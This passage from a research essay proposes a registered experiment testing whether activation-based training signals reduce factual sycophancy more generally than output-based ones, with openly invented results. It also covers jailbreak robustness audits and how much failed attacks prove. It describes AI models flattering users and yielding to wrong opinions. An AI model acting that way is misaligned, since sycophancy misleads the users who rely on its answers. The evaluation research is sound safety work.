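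A probe trained on the original models' activations and then frozen gave the altered models almost the same scores as the originals. The static jailbreak test was less conclusive because it had only 15 prompts. The altered Llama model failed five and the original failed none, and a larger set might have exposed the difference. The altered models show that such a gap can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one.

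Jiang and colleagues also tested five released models on 60 harmful requests each. Zou and colleagues' rerouted Llama 3 8B fulfilled none under any internal change, while the original chat model fulfilled five when steered away from refusal. The difference is small, and zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

The audit may also favour methods that work on activations. Rerouting trains the activations at layers 10 and 20 of this 32-layer model, and the audit perturbs activations in the middle layers. Latent adversarial training exposes the model to similar bounded internal changes. The audit is therefore closer to an in-distribution test for these methods than for ordinary fine-tuning. A fair comparison would match an internal-state method and an output-level method on normal behaviour, then test both against internal changes and attacks through the prompt.

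### How much surviving an attack proves

A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the same attack would probably have broken a weaker one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a ratio. If an attack campaign breaks weak defences with probability $q_1$ and strong ones with probability $q_0$, then $n$ independent failures multiply the odds that the defence is weak by

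$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose a defence is equally likely to be weak or strong. If a single campaign with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$ fails, the probability that the defence is weak falls from 50% to 10%. With $q_0 = 0.85$, the probability falls only to 40%, because that campaign usually breaks strong defences too and its failure was mostly luck. Finding no failures on 520 fixed prompts is even weaker evidence about whether the model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. It lowers the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 43%.

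An evaluator can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ for a new defence by giving the same attackers models of known strength. Jiang and colleagues' altered models could serve as the weak ones in tests that allow internal access. If the attackers can't break those, their failure to break the new defence is little evidence that it is strong. Even a capable team's failure is evidence only up to the level of effort it made, so evaluators should report the attack budget and leave the curve blank beyond it.

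Resistance to attacks also doesn't show how a model handles ordinary shifts. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to harmful content in single-turn conversations. A model could resist every attempt to extract harmful content and still flatter its users or lose its good behaviour in a long conversation. ACT and BCT performed similarly on sycophancy but very differently on jailbreaks, so a ranking based on attacks alone would have misrepresented how they treat an ordinary user with a mistaken opinion.

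## What would a fair experiment look like from start to finish?

The proposed design below tests the claim on sycophancy, and all its results are invented. Sycophancy is a sensible place to start because ACT and BCT reduced it about equally in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so an experimenter can probably match methods on their in-distribution effect.

The experiment has to separate two differences that usually occur together: whether the signal comes from outputs or activations, and whether the change is made to the weights or at run time. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning. When steering is compared with a weight change, the source of the signal often differs too. For example, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*,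 set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two models, choosing weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less probable. This reduced sycophancy on new questions, new phrasings and new kinds of pressure more reliably than steering vectors did. But the pruning used a signal from output probabilities and changed the weights, whereas an ordinary steering vector is derived from activations and applied at run time, so either difference could explain the result.

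### Four methods from one set of examples

Each training pair consists of a plain question and the same question preceded by a user's wrong opinion, stated without reasons. The experimenter keeps pairs where the model answers the plain question correctly but agrees with the user when given the opinion. The experimenter also uses a set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should not change. Some are ordinary instructions, and others quote a reliable source that the model ought to heed. All four methods use the same training examples in the same order.

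| | Change in the weights | Change at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal on activations** | LoRA trained with ACT's loss | Steering vectors trained with ACT's loss |
| **Signal on outputs** | LoRA trained with BCT's loss | Steering vectors trained with BCT's loss |

On prompts where the model's behaviour should stay the same, both losses use the original model's response to the same prompt as the target. The internal-state loss uses the activations from that response, and the output-level loss uses its text.

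The published version of ACT matches activations only on the prompt, so BCT could win merely because its loss covers the answer. To prevent this, the experimenter takes the model's answer to the plain question, appends it to both prompts, and has ACT match activations at every position after the opinion, including those in the answer. A pilot must check that training is stable, since ACT diverged when Irpan and colleagues matched all positions.

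For steering vectors trained on text, *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) used a preference loss, and *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) also describes the ordinary token loss that BCT uses. A vector trained with ACT's loss is less familiar, but at a single layer it reduces to a familiar method. The vector that brings the activations on wrapped prompts $x_w$ closest to those on clean prompts $x_c$ is

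$$v^* = \arg\min_v\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_w) + v - h(x_c)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x_c) - h(x_w)]$$

which is the difference of means.

An experimenter can also write a steering edit into the weights, as Glass and colleagues did, so the columns represent two forms of change, a constant shift on every prompt and an update that depends on the input. LoRA also has more trainable parameters than a vector, so the design gives a cleaner comparison of signals than of forms of change.

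Write $A$ and $O$ for the scores with activation and output signals, with subscripts $W$ for weights and $R$ for run time. The effects of the signal and of the form of change are

$$D_{\text{signal}} = \tfrac12\big[(A_W - O_W) + (A_R - O_R)\big], \qquad D_{\text{form}} = \tfrac12\big[(A_R - A_W) + (O_R - O_W)\big]$$

Adding them gives $A_R - O_W$, the usual comparison of steering with fine-tuning. Steering can come out ahead in that comparison even when the signal makes no difference, and two real effects can cancel and produce a tie. Some evidence suggests that the form of change matters for generalisation. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), fine-tuning deeper layers made an unsafe persona generalise less, but steering at deeper layers did not consistently do so.

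### What the four methods compete against

The untreated model takes every test, and so does a model prompted to judge a claim by its evidence. The prompt is chosen from 20 drafts. Prompts beat steering overall in both AxBench and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), although in the latter steering sometimes matched or beat them on the broadest kind of target.

The *sham* is an intervention built by the same procedure, but from training pairs that contain nothing useful to learn. To make these pairs, the experimenter replaces the user's opinion with an irrelevant remark, such as what the user had for breakfast. The experimenter builds a sham for each of the four methods and scales it to the same off-target KL as the real intervention.

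In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy and also tried ten random vectors of the same length. The random vectors lowered the sycophantic answer's lead by only 0.15 logits on average on Gemma but by 0.76 on Qwen, so some of the apparent benefit on Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

Two more runs check whether the experiment's tests work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, where a difference is known to exist. Here, the null test would compare two sets of answers from the untreated model. The positive control would be a BCT model whose training data also include users who are right. If the tests can't detect this model's advantage over ordinary BCT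 on questions where the user is right, they are unlikely to detect a subtler difference between signals.

### A score that stubborn models can't win

A model can become less sycophantic by ignoring all suggestions, including those from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed an answer because of a claim in the prompt. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a reliable source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Anti-sycophancy prompts and steering also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and reliable sources.

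Fine-tuning can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct suggestions. But the users in that test said they were not sure and gave no evidence, so it isn't obvious that the models should have changed their answers.

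The proposed score averages three rates: how often the model keeps a correct answer when the user is wrong, how often it keeps a correct answer when the user is right, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the prompt quotes a reliable source. The user gives no evidence in the first two cases.

| Rule the model follows | User wrong | User right | Reliable source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
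| Follow any suggestion | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67 |
| Ignore every suggestion | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Avoid whatever is suggested | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33 |
| Weigh the evidence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

Making a sycophantic model stubborn doesn't improve this score, and teaching it to contradict users lowers the score by 34 points. The training pairs never include a user who is right but gives no evidence, so the middle column tests whether a method has taught the model to avoid whatever the user suggests. The three rates should also be reported separately, because methods with opposite faults can get the same score.

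### Decisions to register in advance

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes how, before a study begins, researchers enter their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public site that records the time. They can still depart from the plan, but *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that they should report each departure.

| Decision | Proposed choice |
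|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Olmo 3 7B |
| Training examples | 400 pairs and 400 prompts that should stay unchanged, per model |
| Search | 20 configurations per method, each at nine strengths |
| Validation shift | New wordings of the user's opinion |
| Damage limit | 3 points each on exam questions, school maths and finishing long answers |
| Final training | Five new runs per method and model |
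| Sealed tests | 60 shifts with 150 prompts each, 50 for each part of the score |
| Smallest difference that matters | 6 points |

These models are well behind the current frontier, but they are small enough to train hundreds of times.

Machine learning experiments are hard to register in advance because nobody knows the right learning rate before trying some. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the range of settings or the tuning procedure instead, and running preliminary experiments where researchers lack intuition. In this design, a pilot on a fifth model would set the ranges and check the modified ACT loss.

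Under the registered procedure for choosing settings, the experimenter first discards each method's strengths that break the damage limit. They then find the highest in-distribution score that all four methods can still reach, and take from each method the configuration that reaches it and does best on the validation shift. If several strengths reach the same score, the experimenter uses the weakest. Everything stays frozen after that. The experimenter also tests the five new runs on fresh in-distribution questions. If any two methods differ by more than 3 points on these questions, the match has failed and the verdict is undecided.

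Researchers should split the data once and use the same split for every run. Kelkar and colleagues instead split their questions into new tuning and test halves for each random seed, then used the steering strength chosen most often across seeds. The halves didn't overlap within a seed, but by their own reconstruction, 12% to 15% of each seed's test questions had appeared in another seed's tuning half and so could have influenced the strength.

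A custodian draws the sealed shifts at random from a longer list of candidates. Candidates based on Shapira and colleagues' tests include users who give a rationale for a wrong answer, say which answer they would like to be true, or object only after the model has replied. Others could change the subject, language, difficulty or answer format. *SPINE* (2026) offers conversations of up to 25 turns in which each new challenge responds to the model's last reply, so the methods would share an opening question but face different challenges later.

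All the candidates should concern factual questions. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark whose separate sycophancy tests, such as taking sides or accepting delusions, correlated below 0.3 with one another. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or validation. A method might fail on these other kinds of sycophancy because they are different behaviours, so they belong in a separate report.

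### Why the shift is the unit

With 15 shifts of 150 prompts each, the experimenter has 2,250 paired results. Suppose the difference between two methods on a single prompt has a standard deviation of about 60 points. Treating all 2,250 prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. That interval reflects only how much the result would vary with new prompts from the same 15 shifts. The claim is about situations that nobody has tested, so the experimenter needs to know how much the result would vary with other shifts.

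Psychologists call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment from the 1960s in which two researchers compare how people process nouns and verbs. Each picks a few words at random and tests many people. Both find significant results, but in opposite directions. They have measured their own words precisely but learned little about nouns and verbs in general.

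For shift $s$, let $D_s$ be the signal effect on that shift. The interval for the average over new shifts is

$$\bar D \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of shifts, $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of $D_s$ between them, and $t_{n-1}$ is close to 2. If $\sigma_D$ is 15 points, 15 shifts give $2.145 \times 15/\sqrt{15}$, or about ±8.3 points. To reach ±4 takes about 57 shifts, which is why the design has 60.

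Adding more prompts per shift would barely narrow the interval. With 150 prompts per shift, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with a total of 15. Because variances add, removing this noise completely would still leave a standard deviation of $\sqrt{225 - 25} = 14.1$ points. The interval for 15 shifts would shrink only from ±8.3 to ±7.8.

Similar shifts also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose 60 shifts come in 12 families of five, such as five languages or five school subjects. If results within a family correlate at 0.3, the 60 shifts provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The custodian should therefore draw a few shifts from each of many families.

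Pairing keeps these numbers manageable. Every method faces the same shifts, and some shifts are harder for all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question for the same reason. If two methods' scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction $\rho$. (Miller's example, with a correlation of 0.5, gives the reduction as a third, but his formula gives a half.) The same formula applies to shifts. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 20 points between shifts and the correlation is 0.72, the difference has the 15-point standard deviation used above. If the two methods had faced different sets of 15 shifts, the interval would have been about ±15 points.

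### Training runs and base models

Sixty shifts can't make up for a single training run. If one run happens to find a rule that generalises well, it will do better on many shifts at once, so averaging over shifts doesn't remove its luck. With $r$ runs per method, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ for the variation in the difference from one run to the next, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r}}$$

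With 60 shifts and an assumed $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 5 points, the interval depends on $r$ like this:

| Training runs per method | 1 | 5 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, in points | ±10.5 | ±5.8 | ±4.4 | ±3.8 |

The experimenter does five runs on each of four models, for 20 runs in total. For each run, the experimenter draws a new sample of 80% of the training examples and a new random seed, and uses both for all four methods, so the runs are paired too.

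A fair experiment includes every run in its results. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs can score substantially higher than a typical one, even when only the seed varies. An average can also mislead if the runs fall into two groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), two of the image models generalised well with most seeds but much worse with one or two, though only the order of the training data differed. A plot with one point per run would show such a split.

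The choice of base model may matter more than any of this. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took seven models that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each one 14 times. The pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. The researchers chose those seven to cover the whole range, which inflates the figure, but generalisation also varied more between pretraining seeds than between fine-tuning seeds in 43 randomly chosen models.

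For this reason the verdict applies only to the four models tested. To extend it to language models in general, the experimenter would have to treat models as a sample too. If the signal effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, that variation alone would give an interval of ±6.4 points with four models.

### Checking the automatic judge

About half the shifts use multiple-choice questions, which a program can score. The other half need free-text answers, partly because a vector can push the model towards a particular answer letter. This problem made some two-option results in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) unusable as evidence about sycophancy.

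Free text needs an automatic judge, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports the complaint that most sycophancy judges have not been checked against human opinion. A judge can also make different errors on each of the methods being compared. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge rated work that people had produced with GPT models an average of 0.29 points higher than work produced with Claude models, while human raters put the average difference at 0.12.

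The same could happen here if, say, steered models hedge and fine-tuned models answer bluntly. So after the sealed run, people who don't know which method produced an answer would label a random sample from each. The experimenter then corrects the judge's average for each method by the average gap between human and judge labels in that sample:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate} + \text{mean}(\text{human} - \text{judge})$$

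*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a related correction with confidence intervals.

The correction adds noise, and keeping that noise small takes many labels. If the judge and the human disagree on 10% of answers, 400 labels for each kind of signal leave the corrected difference uncertain by ±4.4 points, as much as everything else in the experiment combined. With 1,600 labels for each (3,200 in all), the uncertainty falls to ±2.2 points on the free-text half and ±1.1 on the overall score. The full interval is then about ±4.5 points.

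### What would count for and against

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two methods are equal, since small experiments rarely find significant differences. The design therefore needs a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) requires the margin to be based on the intended use and fixed in advance. Here it is 6 points, because training on activations takes extra instrumentation and a developer might reasonably decide that a smaller gain isn't worth the extra work. A margin of 4 or 8 could also be defended if it were chosen before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the outcomes were known, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory.

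The verdicts follow a scheme like that of *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), applied in this order:

1. *No meaningful difference*, if the 90% interval for the signal effect lies entirely between −6 and +6. This counts against the claim.
2. *For the claim*, if the 95% interval lies entirely above zero.
3. *Against the claim*, if the 95% interval lies entirely below zero, in which case output signals generalise further.
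4. *Undecided* otherwise.

The 90% interval in the first rule is the usual choice because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The order of the rules matters in very precise experiments, where a reliable advantage of 2 points would count as no meaningful difference.

Under the assumptions above, if the true advantage were 6 points, the experiment would support the claim about three times in four. If the signal made no difference, the experiment would correctly show no difference about two times in three. These odds are decent but not high, so an experiment with 15 shifts could settle little.

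### Three invented results

Suppose all four methods score 82 in-distribution. These are three sets of scores they might get on the sealed shifts.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation signal, weights | 78 | 68 | 75 |
| Output signal, weights | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Activation signal, run time | 76 | 77 | 71 |
| Output signal, run time | 68 | 76 | 69 |
| Prompt | 80 | 72 | 73 |
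| Shams, average | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Untreated model | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| **Signal effect (95% interval)** | 8.5 (4 to 13) | 0.5 (−4 to 5) | 3.5 (−1 to 8) |
| **Effect of run-time form** | −1.5 | 8.5 | −2.5 |

Result 1 supports the claim. Activation signals generalise further with both forms of change, the shams have almost no effect, and the whole interval is above zero. The experimenter could conclude that, for factual sycophancy in these four models, a training signal on activations generalises better to new conditions than one on text. They would need the causal checks described earlier to show that the model has learned to weigh evidence in the way its designers intended. The result also gives developers no reason to drop their prompt, which beats all four methods.

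Result 2 counts against the claim. Steering built from activations scores 77 and ordinary fine-tuning scores 68, which a conventional study would have reported as support. But steering vectors trained on text do just as well, and LoRA trained on activations does no better than LoRA trained on text. The 90% interval for the signal effect runs from −3.3 to 4.3, inside the margin. The advantage comes from the form of the change, so researchers who want to explain it should study constant pushes rather than activation losses. The separate sham scores matter because an average could hide a different explanation. If the run-time shams had scored 75 and the others 57, the average would be the same, but the benefit of run-time changes would apparently come from disturbing the model in any direction.

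Result 3 is undecided. The estimate favours activation signals, but the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 7.3, so it neither excludes zero nor stays inside the margin. The experimenter can rule out an advantage much above 8 points, but it would be wrong to report that the methods perform equally. It would also be wrong to report that activation signals work only in the weights. The gap there is 5 points instead of 2, but the interval for the difference between those gaps is roughly ±9 points, about twice as wide as the one for the signal effect. A new registered study with new shifts would avoid the excess false positives that come from adding shifts until the result becomes significant.

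### Objections

*The experiment costs too much.* Sixteen combinations of method and model, with 20 configurations and five final runs each, require 400 training runs. The 80 finished models write 720,000 answers, not counting the baselines. Each run is short because it trains a small model on 800 examples, so the 60 shifts and 3,200 human labels may well cost more than the runs.

A team without the resources for the full design should drop models before it drops shifts. Testing one model with 20 runs per method gives an interval about as wide as the full design's, and a clear answer about that model. With only five shifts, the results wouldn't support a clear conclusion about any model. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that significant improvements found in small language-processing comparisons tend to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse it. Several teams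 could also share one sealed set, provided they all freeze their methods before anyone opens it.

Matching is artificial, because nobody would in practice weaken a good method so that it performs no better than its rivals in-distribution. Medicine has had an answer to this objection since 1967, when Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished *explanatory* trials, which test whether and how a treatment works under controlled conditions, from *pragmatic* trials, which measure how much good it does in ordinary practice. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* describes their example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the control group also waits 30 days before radiotherapy, so only the drug differs. In a pragmatic trial, the control group has radiotherapy at once, as real patients would, because the delay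 is a drawback of using the drug.

The matched comparison is an explanatory trial, because the claim that activation signals generalise further is about why a method works. But if the main advantage of activation signals were that they allow much stronger interventions without damage, the matched comparison would not show it.

For a release decision, each method should be tested as people would really use it. The same sealed shifts can serve for both this test and the matched comparison if each method enters twice, once at the matched setting and once as its supporters would deploy it. The deployed versions may use different data, combine methods or add a prompt, but they should have the same total budget of compute and staff time and the same damage limit. Their scores show which product is best on these shifts, and a developer should base the release decision on them.

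The deployed comparison can't predict which method will win in the next case. If steering wins because its supporters wrote better training examples, a rival can copy the examples and catch up within a week. If it wins because of the signal, as in Result 1, it would keep its advantage even if every method got better examples. Activation signals may also win the matched comparison while a plain prompt wins the deployed one. A developer would then ship the prompt, while a researcher would have good reason to keep working on activation losses.
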